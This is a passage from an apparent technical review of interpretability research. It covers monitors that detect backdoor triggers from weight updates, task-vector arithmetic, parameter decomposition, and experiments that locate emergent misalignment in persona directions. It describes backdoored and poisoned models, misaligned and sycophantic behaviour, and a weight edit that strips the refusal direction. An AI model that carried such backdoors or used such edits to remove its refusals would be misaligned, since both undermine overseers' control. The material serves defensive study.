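| All weights trained, two types of trigger | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| All weights trained, several triggers at once | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

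The text of *Watch the Weights* gives a range of 93 to 100% for all nine setups, but that range leaves out the LoRA model with several triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor did worse there because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations and had already widened the ranges. With rarer trigger words, the rate from the prompt rose to 53%, but the rate after the answer rose only to 70%, so common trigger words explain at most part of the failure. The quality of the poisoned data also seems to matter. In an earlier version, where the models trained on all weights had become incoherent, the monitor flagged between 56% and 99% of triggered requests after the answer.

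On the five models with poisoned feedback, the monitor still did far better than BEAT, an existing detector that uses only a model's outputs. BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered requests at a false positive rate of 2%.

The researchers also tested whether the monitor flagged questions about subjects that developers had trained models to forget. It flagged 91% of conversations for a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, 95% for one trained to block harmful content, and 36% for one that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

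These tests suit the method because the tested behaviour is rare in ordinary use. But emergent misalignment changes answers to everyday questions, so the calibration conversations would probably contain it and the monitor would treat it as normal.

#### What the singular vectors contain

Singular values rank directions by how much the weights changed along them, which may have little to do with the behaviour of interest. The singular vectors must also be perpendicular, so one vector can mix several behaviours whose real directions overlap.

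Zhong and Raghunathan examined the directions from three public chat models. For each direction, they searched a million conversations for those with the highest and lowest cosine similarity to it, and GPT-5.1 summarised what these conversations had in common. About half of the descriptions for OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and two thirds of those for Qwen 2.5 7B, contained the word "multilingual". Some rarer descriptions were more specific. Emoji were mentioned in the descriptions of 26 directions for Qwen, two for Llama and one for OLMo. Qwen also used emoji most often, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, but OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in 6%, so the number of directions is only a rough guide to behaviour.

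OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could compare it with the directions. Political content made up roughly 2 to 4% of the data but matched no direction. Mathematics made up 5 to 8% and matched 1.5% of the directions. They suggest that including data on a topic may not be enough to change behaviour, and OLMo was indeed poor at mathematics. Alternatively, the directions may exist but be missing from the summaries.

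### Why adding an update can work

Adding a scaled update works if the model responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights. For two updates τ₁ and τ₂ with scales α and β, the behaviour measure changes by approximately

$$\alpha \, \nabla f \cdot \tau_1 + \beta \, \nabla f \cdot \tau_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \alpha^2 \tau_1^\top K \tau_1 + \alpha \beta \, \tau_1^\top K \tau_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \beta^2 \tau_2^\top K \tau_2$$

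where K is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The first two terms are the linear effects. The term with αβ is the interaction between the updates, and it becomes negligible when both are short. In the earlier toy model, f is the product of two weights that start at (1, 3). Adding (0.1, 0) raises f by 0.3 and adding (0, 0.1) raises it by 0.1. Adding both raises it by 0.41, almost exactly the sum. With updates ten times as long, the separate effects are 3 and 1, but the joint effect is 5.

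Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, but the model's outputs may still not change linearly with the weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested this on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Adding the task vectors of eight image classification tasks to one CLIP model raised its average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. Using the same vectors in a linear approximation of the model raised it only to 57.1%, so most of the improvement relied on the model's non-linear behaviour.

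Weight disentanglement is the proposed explanation for why task vectors can be combined. Each vector changes the model's outputs mainly on its own kind of input, so a vector for traffic signs has little effect on satellite images, and the vectors can be combined even if each acts non-linearly. This held well near the original weights but broke down when the vectors were scaled by more than 1. It is less reassuring for emergent misalignment, which affects many kinds of input.

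### When task vectors interfere

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured the interaction between task vectors in language models. They first predict the merged model's output scores for the next token, assuming no interaction:

$$\ell_{\text{add}} = \ell_{\alpha, 0} + \ell_{0, \beta} - \ell_{0, 0}$$

Here ℓ_{α,β} denotes the scores after adding α times one vector and β times the other. The prediction uses the model's real outputs with each vector alone, so it already includes any non-linearity along a single vector. The scores are converted to probabilities, and the error ratio is the merged model's distance from the prediction divided by its distance from the original model. A ratio of zero means that the vectors combine exactly as predicted.

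For Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming prompts, with all vectors scaled to the same length, the ratio was 2.5% for the vectors trained on code and mathematics and 8.5% for those trained on code and safety. It was at most 0.5% for a code vector and a random vector, so testing with a random vector reveals little about how two trained vectors will interact. Zhu and colleagues also could not predict the interference from simple comparisons of the weights or the training data.

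The result also depended on the prompt and its template. Interference was higher for the code and safety pair than for the code and mathematics pair by 6.0 percentage points on programming prompts and 7.6 on general instructions, but by only 0.1 on mathematics problems. On another set of programming prompts, the gap was 6.9 points. With those same prompts, it shrank to 0.3 in the template used in fine-tuning and grew to 12.5 in a chat template that the vectors had not been trained on.

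Zhu and colleagues say the training template hides the interference. According to a companion study they cite, such templates greatly increase the total change from the original model, so the interaction is still present but makes up only a small share of that change. Someone who tests an edited model only in its training format could therefore miss the interference. However, the main measurements cover only the first token of each answer, and tests of whether the merged models wrote working code were inconclusive.

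### Weight edits and activation shifts

Steering with a fixed vector cannot match a weight edit, because the edit's effect depends on the input. Steering methods that calculate the added vector from the activations come much closer.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how close for the MLP block of a modern language model. With activations h, the block computes W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h, φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. To first order, small changes to the three matrices alter the output by

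$$\Delta W_d \, m + W_d \big[ \varphi'(W_g h) \odot W_u h \odot \Delta W_g h + \varphi(W_g h) \odot \Delta W_u h \big]$$

Shifting the activations by Δh before the block gives the same bracketed expression, with W_gΔh in place of ΔW_g h and W_uΔh in place of ΔW_u h, but not the first term, ΔW_d m. A shift applied after the block can supply that term if the shift can vary with the input.

Adila and colleagues give a small example in which weight editing and steering can each produce changes that the other cannot. A layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) equals x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. The x term reaches the output through a skip connection, which bypasses the weights. Editing the layer's last weight changes the output to x + αF(x), while steering that rescales the whole output gives β(x + F(x)).

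| Input | Original output | Weight edit, α = 0 | Steering, β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The weight edit can halve the output for positive inputs without changing it for negative ones, which this kind of steering cannot do. Steering can change the output for negative inputs, where α has no effect because F is zero. Using both lets us weight x and F(x) separately. In Adila and colleagues' experiments, training both together improved on the better of the two methods alone by up to 3.8%, but only when they forced the two to learn different directions.

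Steering after each full block with an activation-dependent shift came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average. A single fixed vector reproduces less of the effect of training. When Wu and colleagues added one activation direction at one layer of an untrained model, the largest shifts towards a belief were 30 to 60% of those that training produced. The vectors u_i in *Watch the Weights* have the same limitation, because the monitor discards v_i, which determine the inputs that cause each change.

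## Splitting all of a network's weights into components

All these ways of obtaining a weight direction start from a behaviour or a fine-tuning run that someone has chosen. Researchers who don't know in advance what to look for can instead try to split the whole trained model. They treat its weights as one vector θ and look for components that add up to it:

$$\theta = \sum_c \theta_c$$

Each component supplies a candidate weight direction. Ideally, the model needs only a few components on any one input, perhaps some for closing a bracket and others for choosing a pronoun. The singular vectors of a weight update also split it into pieces, but they depend only on the weights, whereas parameter decomposition also uses the model's outputs on data to decide how to split the weights.

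### Why the weights alone do not determine the split

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. One mechanism reads the first input and writes (2, 1), and another reads the second input and writes (1, 2). The layer's matrix is the sum of the two, which we can call A and B:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

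Both pieces have rank 1. But singular value decomposition splits the same matrix into two different rank-1 pieces:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

There are infinitely many other splits. If W = UVᵀ, then W = (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible matrix M. Each M gives a different pair of rank-1 pieces, unless it only rescales or reorders the columns of U.

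Suppose the first input stands for an open bracket and the second for a woman's name, and the two never occur together. For the input (1, 0), A alone gives the correct output (2, 1). The singular pieces give (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so the layer needs both. If the layer instead received only the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), each would need both A and B but only one singular piece. Choosing the better split therefore requires knowing which inputs the layer receives, as well as W.

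*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which requires three things of its components. They must sum to the model's weights (faithfulness), as few as possible should be necessary on any input (minimality), and each should use as little machinery as possible (simplicity). Without faithfulness, one could fit new matrices that imitate the model's outputs. Without minimality, the singular pieces would be as good as A and B. Without simplicity, one could leave W whole as a single component, since that also gives one component per input.

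### From attributions to random ablation

Attribution-based decomposition learns the components by gradient descent. For each input, it uses a gradient attribution to estimate how much each component matters to the output. The simplest form is ∇f(θ) · θ_c, a first-order estimate of how much an output f would fall if component θ_c were removed from the weights θ. The method then runs the model using only the sum of the k components with the largest attributions as its weights. Training adjusts the components to reduce the difference between this output and the original. Other terms in the loss push the components to sum to θ and penalise the total rank of the active ones.

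Each component takes up as much memory as the whole model, which rules out large networks. The attribution is also a linear estimate of the effect of removing a component, and it can be inaccurate because removal is a large change.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) avoids both problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-1 subcomponents u_c v_cᵀ, where v_c determines what the subcomponent reads and u_c what it writes. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. A separate network learns to predict each one's causal importance g_c on the current input. A value of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output, and a value of 1 means that it has to stay. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask m_c:

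$$W' = \sum_c m_c \, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

Here r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. If the predicted importance of a necessary subcomponent is too low, the masks shrink it and the output changes. A penalty on the sum of |g_c|ᵖ discourages predicting high importance for every subcomponent, which would also keep the output correct. Each subcomponent has rank 1 and belongs to one matrix, so researchers have to group subcomponents afterwards to find larger mechanisms.

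### Why random ablation is not enough

A decomposition can pass a simple ablation test without describing how the model works. Suppose the toy layer sometimes receives both inputs at once, as (1, 1), and outputs (3, 3). Both A and B are necessary for this output. Now add a third component C, whose four entries are all 1.5, and a fourth, −C. The four components still sum to W. One could claim that (1, 0) needs only A, (0, 1) only B, and (1, 1) only C. This claim passes the test, because removing all the other components at once gives the correct output in each case. It also uses fewer components per input than before.

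Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that one could continue in this way until every training example had its own component. The result would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model computes its answers.

Removing only some of the supposedly unnecessary components exposes the deception. For the input (1, 0), removing C but leaving −C changes the output from (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5). Random masks on C and −C cause an average error of 0.5 in each output, a third of the worst-case error. With 100 such pairs, random masks would typically cause an error of about 6, compared with 150 in the worst case. Training with random masks can therefore miss combinations that ruin the output.

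For this reason, the adversarial parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues also searches for the worst masks. It adjusts the r_c by gradient ascent to maximise the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original model's. Training then changes the subcomponents and their predicted importance to reduce that divergence. Any part of W that the subcomponents leave out goes into a remainder matrix, which the search can also remove.

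An unlimited search would be too strict. If 100 unused circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, their sum is typically about 0.1. A search that removed only the negative ones could raise the sum to about 0.5, even though none of the circuits matters in practice. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore apply the same masks to every text in a batch, so that the search can't fit the masks to the noise in one text.

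The training loss also includes a penalty meant to separate unrelated mechanisms that share a rank-1 matrix. Two mechanisms can share one when they write the same vector, because uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ. For a subcomponent that is fully important s times in a batch, the penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). This expression is about 4,609 for one subcomponent that is fully important 512 times, but totals about 4,099 for two that are fully important 256 times each, so splitting the mechanisms lowers the penalty.

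### Reconstructing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for directions that reconstruct gradients. They take the gradient of the difference D between the model's output on an input x and a reference output y, and approximate it with a few learned low-rank directions d_c:

$$\nabla_\theta D\big(f(x; \theta), y\big) \approx \sum_{c \in S(x)} a_c(x) \, d_c$$

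S(x) is the small set of directions used for x, and a_c(x) are their coefficients. In the toy layer, with squared distance and a reference output of zero, the gradient is 2A for the input (1, 0) and 2B for (0, 1). The method could therefore recover the same two directions as before. If the reference output is (2, 0) instead, the gradient for (1, 0) has only one non-zero entry and no longer points along A.

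The directions d_c don't have to sum to θ. They describe which changes to the weights would alter an output, whereas the ablation methods describe which parts of the existing weights produce it. Local loss landscape decomposition therefore suits training data attribution, since training examples also change the weights through gradients. But it doesn't measure how much of each direction the weights already contain, so there is no obvious way to remove one. Chrisman and colleagues report recovering known subnetworks almost perfectly in toy models, and also applied the method to a transformer and an image network.

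### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a collection of text. They excluded the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, leaving about 28 million weights in 24 matrices. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents they provided, and an average token needed 205. Going by its stated dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has around 540 million weights, far more than the model itself.

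The table shows the model's loss on new text with different subcomponents left on. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
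| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The necessary subcomponents thus preserve much of the model's behaviour but lose most of what it learned late in training. The adversarial results are worse. Random masks gave a KL divergence of 0.24 from the original predictions, 20 steps of adversarial search raised it to 0.83, and 320 steps raised it to 40. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore strongly affect the model's predictions, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much robustness is enough.

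#### What individual subcomponents do

Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. One pair in the second layer makes the model attend to recent tokens. It works across several attention heads, the parallel units that researchers usually study separately. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

In another example, "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Removing one subcomponent from the last attention layer changed its top prediction to "his". Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce "her". They first searched without adversarial masks, which switch the other subcomponents partly on in whatever way most lowers the probability of "her". This search found a set of six that raised the probability to 0.895 on its own. The six are far from a full account of how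 the model chooses the word, because adversarial masks lowered the probability to below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial masks from the start kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the worst masks lowered the probability to 0.443.

The model predicted a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. With both removed, the model favoured other closing marks, so the two subcomponents seem to specify which kind of bracket to close.

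#### How stable the split is

Providing eight times as many subcomponents hardly changed the number that training used, which suggests that the method does not simply use every subcomponent available. But the subcomponents themselves varied between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the vectors u and 0.52 for the vectors v, compared with about 0.13 before training. For the complete rank-1 matrices, which are the weight directions, it was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The added requirements narrow the choice of split without making it unique, and Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct split exists.

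They also edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects, even though they had picked a task that suited the decomposition.

### Narrower targets and larger models

Decomposing a whole model is wasteful if you only want to study one behaviour. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two directions in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete but had little effect on the other.

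Two sentences provide little evidence of how the same subcomponents behave on other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) train on both general text and the target text in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. The subcomponents must account for the target outputs with the remainder matrices partly or wholly removed, but those matrices stay fully on for general text. Mechanisms that the network never uses on the target text therefore end up in the remainder and don't need to be split.

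Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a 12-layer model, using the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to these prompts erased both completions and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. Swapping the output vectors of two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". When they left out the general text, removing any of the resulting subcomponents had large side effects.

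Larger models may need different methods. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied adversarial decomposition to one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. A language model then looked for the odd one out among five texts, four of which had activated the same subcomponent, and found it 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The test covered only one matrix and used a rival group's implementation of a method that needs careful tuning, so it doesn't prove that adversarial decomposition fails at this scale.

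Cao and colleagues' own method reached 62%. It switches each weight component on or off together with a feature of the model's activations, and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output directly. They also applied it to a matrix in Qwen-3-8B. But their loss doesn't require the components to sum to the matrix or the model's output to be preserved under partial ablation, so the method lacks two of the safeguards against invented components.

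### Towards locating a behaviour such as sycophancy

To look for the weights behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, researchers could decompose the model on prompts where it flatters the user and on matched prompts where it disagrees politely. Subcomponents that matter only for the flattering answers could then be tested for a causal effect on sycophancy. The matched prompts are essential. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the pronoun analysis with "The prince lost his crown", 95 of the 150 subcomponents from the princess sentence reappeared at the same positions, so most of the subcomponents involved in choosing "her" were not specific to that choice.

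Decomposition could also help explain what fine-tuning changed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each training gradient in terms of the existing subcomponents, or decomposing only the weight update from fine-tuning. They tried neither approach. An update may also contain something that no combination of the existing subcomponents can express.

None of these studies located sycophancy or any other broad trait. Their clearest successes concern single tokens, such as a pronoun or "np", while sycophancy develops over a whole answer and depends on what the user believes. It may involve thousands of subcomponents that the model also uses to be polite or to agree with true statements. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a network can have several mechanisms for the same task, and that a decomposition may miss some of them because the others are enough to reproduce the output. Removing every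 subcomponent the decomposition identified could therefore leave the model as sycophantic as before.

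## Testing whether the behaviour depends on the direction

Fine-tuning differences, singular vectors and decompositions all supply candidate directions, but none shows that a behaviour depends on the direction found. People may also mean different things when they say that a behaviour is located in a direction, and each meaning needs its own test.

### What "located in a direction" can mean

Researchers can test whether moving along the direction is enough to produce the behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction to the weights or, for an activation direction, to a layer's activations while the model runs. The behaviour should become more frequent as the multiple grows, and the model's text should stay coherent.

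The claim may instead be that the direction is necessary, so that removing it abolishes the behaviour. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, removing them from the activations h means replacing h with

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

This operation, called ablation or projection, sets the component of h along each column to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged.

A direction can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose p and q are the amounts present along two directions, fine-tuning raises both from 0 to 1, and the model gives harmful answers whenever p + q is at least 1. Setting p to 1 in the original model produces harmful answers, but setting p to 0 in the fine-tuned model doesn't stop them, because q is still 1. If the threshold were 2, setting p to 0 in the fine-tuned model would stop the harmful answers, but setting p to 1 in the original model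 wouldn't produce them.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses a related case mathematically, using an idealised model that stores the same information in several places. In that model, a component can look important when activations are copied from one run into another, but unimportant when its weights are ablated. An ablation that leaves the behaviour unchanged therefore doesn't prove that the component is irrelevant.

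Two further claims often go unstated. The first is that the model keeps its other abilities after the removal, which matters because a model that can no longer write sentences would also stop giving harmful advice. The second is that the behaviour doesn't return by another route. It might return in the first version of the example if someone removed both p and q and later training raised q again.

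### Hase and colleagues on editing facts

Changing a behaviour by editing one part of a model is weak evidence that the behaviour was located there, as research on factual knowledge showed in 2023. Kevin Meng and colleagues had used a method called causal tracing to find where models store facts. It adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which makes "Seattle" improbable. It then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the probability comes back. The results pointed to early and middle layers, and an editing method called ROME could change facts by editing those layers.

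In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the tracing effect at a layer predicts how well ROME can replace a fact by editing that layer. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

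ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer but the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing still explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance in editing success. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Their experiments concern layers and short factual sentences, but the same caution applies to directions, because a direction that produces misaligned answers when added may be one of many that would do so.

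### Nadaf's experiments on activations

Nadaf, an independent researcher working alone, tested all four claims on emergent misalignment. The study covers only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion weights, so it can't establish how other models behave.

To find candidate directions, Nadaf had the original model read the same answer twice, after one prompt that described its writer as dangerously reckless and another that described the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflects what the model had been told about the writer. The main differences gave a "persona subspace" of up to four directions at each of three layers, which Nadaf saved before any fine-tuning. About 82% of a version shared by four subject areas lay outside a subspace built in the same way from style contrasts such as formal and casual, so the persona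 subspace captures more than writing style.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona subspace from the activations at every token. Nadaf turned off the removal before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned. A judge model scored answers to 83 groups of questions, and the table gives the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent. The last two rows come from the weight experiments described below.

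| Intervention | Rate without it | Rate with it | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace removed from activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Subspace removed from activations after fine-tuning | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Subspace removed from the weight gradient | 26.7% | 26.6% | Not run |
| Weight gradient restricted to the subspace | 26.7% | 11.5% | Not run |

Removing the persona subspace during fine-tuning prevented the misalignment completely. The rate was only 0.02% after a second pass through the data, and zero with a dataset about extreme sports. The subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's usual assistant character (mean cosine similarity 0.565), so removing it might simply have disrupted that character. But the rate stayed at zero when Nadaf first took the assistant direction out of the subspace.

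Removing the subspace from a finished model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf can't tell whether the rest arose through other mechanisms or whether removal is less effective at this stage. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also found a partial effect. When they ablated a model's own persona direction after training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from about 21% to about 10%. Ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%.

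To test sufficiency, Nadaf added the leading persona direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, at the same three layers. A dose of 0.1 means that the added vector was a tenth of the activations' typical length. As the dose rose from 0.10 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05, misaligned answers went from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. At a dose of 0.5, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent, so results at doses that high are little use for studying misalignment. This experiment added one direction per layer, whereas the removal experiments took away up to four, so the evidence for sufficiency and the evidence for necessity don't concern exactly the same set of directions.

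#### The loss of the trained behaviour

The successful intervention also removed what fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The model gave the risky financial advice it had been trained on about 90% of the time without the intervention and never with it. Nadaf had required in advance that this rate fall by no more than 5 percentage points.

The experiment can't distinguish whether the reckless financial advice and the broad misalignment declined together because such advice is itself misaligned or because of a broader loss. The judge scored both on the same alignment scale, with different cut-offs, so anything that made all answers look more aligned would reduce both. A harmless fine-tune kept its behaviour completely under the same removal, but its answers were already aligned, so this was also bound to happen.

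The removal may have eliminated either a disposition to be harmful or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, including in fiction. Nadaf didn't test whether the model could still write a villain's dialogue, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the direction is necessary during training than that the model's other abilities survive.

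### The same subspace in the weights

For the weight experiments, Nadaf trained adapters only on the two matrices in each layer that write to the model's running activations. If U contains the persona directions from all three layers, each training step replaced the gradient of the adapter's B factor with

$$\nabla B \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)\, \nabla B$$

This is meant to stop the adapter from writing anything along U. It had no visible effect on misalignment, and the model learned the narrow task about as well as it did with the ordinary gradient (82% compared with 80%).

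A little algebra shows how misalignment can survive. Let W₀ be the original matrix and ΔW the adapter's change to it, with UᵀΔW = 0. If training in earlier layers changes the matrix's input from x to x + δ, the output along U changes by

$$U^\top (W_0 + \Delta W)(x + \delta) - U^\top W_0 x = U^\top W_0 \delta$$

The original weights can therefore write more strongly along the persona directions even though the adapter writes nothing along them. Removing the subspace from the activations blocks this contribution too.

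With the gradient restricted to U, 11.5% of the model's answers were still misaligned, though performance on the narrow task fell to 51%. As in the example with p and q, training within U seems able to produce some misalignment, but training can also produce it in other ways. Without a control that restricts the gradient to a random subspace of the same size, it is unclear whether U is special in this respect.

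Removing a different weight subspace did have an effect. Nadaf took eight output directions from the updates of three adapters that had made the model misaligned. Ordinary fine-tuning put 17% of its change to B into these directions, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance. The original model was also sensitive to changes along these directions, with about seven times the total curvature of a random subspace.

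Preventing fine-tuning from using these eight directions lowered the misalignment margin, the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones, by 0.54. Blocking a random subspace instead lowered it by 0.15. The effect is small and was measured with only one seed, and the evidence for it is borderline when each prompt is counted once (p = 0.052). Blocking the eight directions also reduced the model's preference for writing in character as a bad author when asked to, from a margin of 9.3 to 3.5. With the random subspace blocked, that margin was 9.6.

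#### Editing the finished weights

Nadaf also tried three edits to finished weights, and all of them failed:

- Removing a direction for harmful disposition, after taking out what it shared with the ability to depict bad characters, lowered that ability at least as much as it lowered misalignment.
- Subtracting the persona component from three misaligned adapters removed only 0.3% of their weight change and did not selectively reduce misalignment.
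- Projecting the persona subspace out of six matrices in the original model did not make the model harder to push towards misalignment. Injecting the persona direction began to work at the same dose as before, 0.15, and its effect then rose about 21% faster with the dose.

After the last edit, Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again and found about 97% of it inside the space the edit was meant to clear. The other layers presumably still wrote along those directions. The injection result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that could no longer produce the direction itself could still respond normally when the direction is added to its activations.

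All three edits treat the persona directions as outputs of the matrices that write to the running activations, so they are three versions of the same approach. Nadaf measured only log-probabilities in these tests and did not sample answers from the edited models.

A weight edit can reproduce an activation projection exactly if it covers every matrix that writes to the running activations, including the one that converts tokens to vectors. For a unit direction u, each such matrix W becomes W − uuᵀW, and no layer can then write along u. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) applied full or partial versions of this edit to the refusal direction in five models, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 90% to 6% on average. Nadaf's failures therefore don't rule out removing a behaviour by editing finished weights.

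### A cosine similarity of 0.04

Comparing the directions can also make weight and activation results appear to conflict. A rank-1 adapter adds b(a · x) to a layer's output, so its output vector b can be compared with the activation direction for misalignment. In one such comparison, the cosine similarity was 0.04, which means the two directions were nearly perpendicular. They were still somewhat closer than random directions usually are, since two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude.

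An adapter can cause misalignment through a direction that it hardly writes along, because later layers transform what it writes. Suppose the activations have two coordinates and the misalignment direction is (0, 1). If the adapter writes (1, 0.04), its output has a cosine similarity of 0.04 with that direction. If the next layer then adds five times the first coordinate to the second, the result is (1, 5.04), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the misalignment direction.

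Even when b has a low cosine similarity with the misalignment direction, the adapter can add a large component along it if b is long or a · x is large. The adapter may also cause misalignment without using that direction. One can distinguish these cases by leaving the adapter on and ablating the direction in the later layers. If the misaligned answers disappear, the adapter's effect depends on that direction.

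A better weight-space counterpart to an activation direction u is the gradient of u · h with respect to the weights, because it accounts for the effect of the intervening layers. Nadaf notes that computing this gradient takes only one backward pass per prompt, but did not compute it.

### Matched controls

Many of these experiments compare the chosen direction with a random direction of the same length or a random subspace of the same size. This comparison rules out the possibility that any disturbance at all would have the same effect, but in weight space it rules out very little else. Nadaf compared several directions with the gradient of the misalignment margin at the original weights. The first three rows are first training steps on different data.

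| Direction | Cosine similarity with the gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with requests and answers mismatched | 0.0316 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

Training used around 10 billion weights in this comparison, so a random direction's cosine similarity is typically about 0.00001. Insecure code scores over 6,000 times as high as the random direction, but harmless chat scores even higher, so the insecure code score doesn't show a special connection with misalignment. Any step that makes the model write plausible text apparently moves this margin. The completed updates of three adapters that did make the model misaligned scored only 0.003 to 0.004.

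The educational version of the code is a closer comparison, and insecure code exceeded it by only about 0.0014. The first step also predicted quite well which prompts' margins would move during training (a correlation of about 0.8), but it did so for the educational data too.

Nadaf's main experiment on activations has the same weakness. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 0.1% of the squared length of the activations. The persona subspace contains much more, so removing it disturbs the model more. A stricter control would remove another subspace that the model uses as heavily. Nadaf acknowledges not having done this.

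*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control of this kind for sparse autoencoder features. It adds other active features to a control set in random order until removing the set would remove about as much activation as removing the features under test. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* drew its controls from the 200 features that fine-tuning had shifted most. Steering with 50 of these, chosen at random, produced coherent misaligned answers in at most 0.2% of cases on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the features chosen for their meaning. This is better evidence than a comparison with arbitrary directions, because fine-tuning had also shifted the control features.

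Another useful control is to ablate a direction that looked promising but failed an earlier check, as *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) does. If ablating it also changes the behaviour, the ablation is probably disturbing the model generally. Drake and Eberstadt similarly ablated a direction taken from a model trained on different harmful data, and the misalignment remained.

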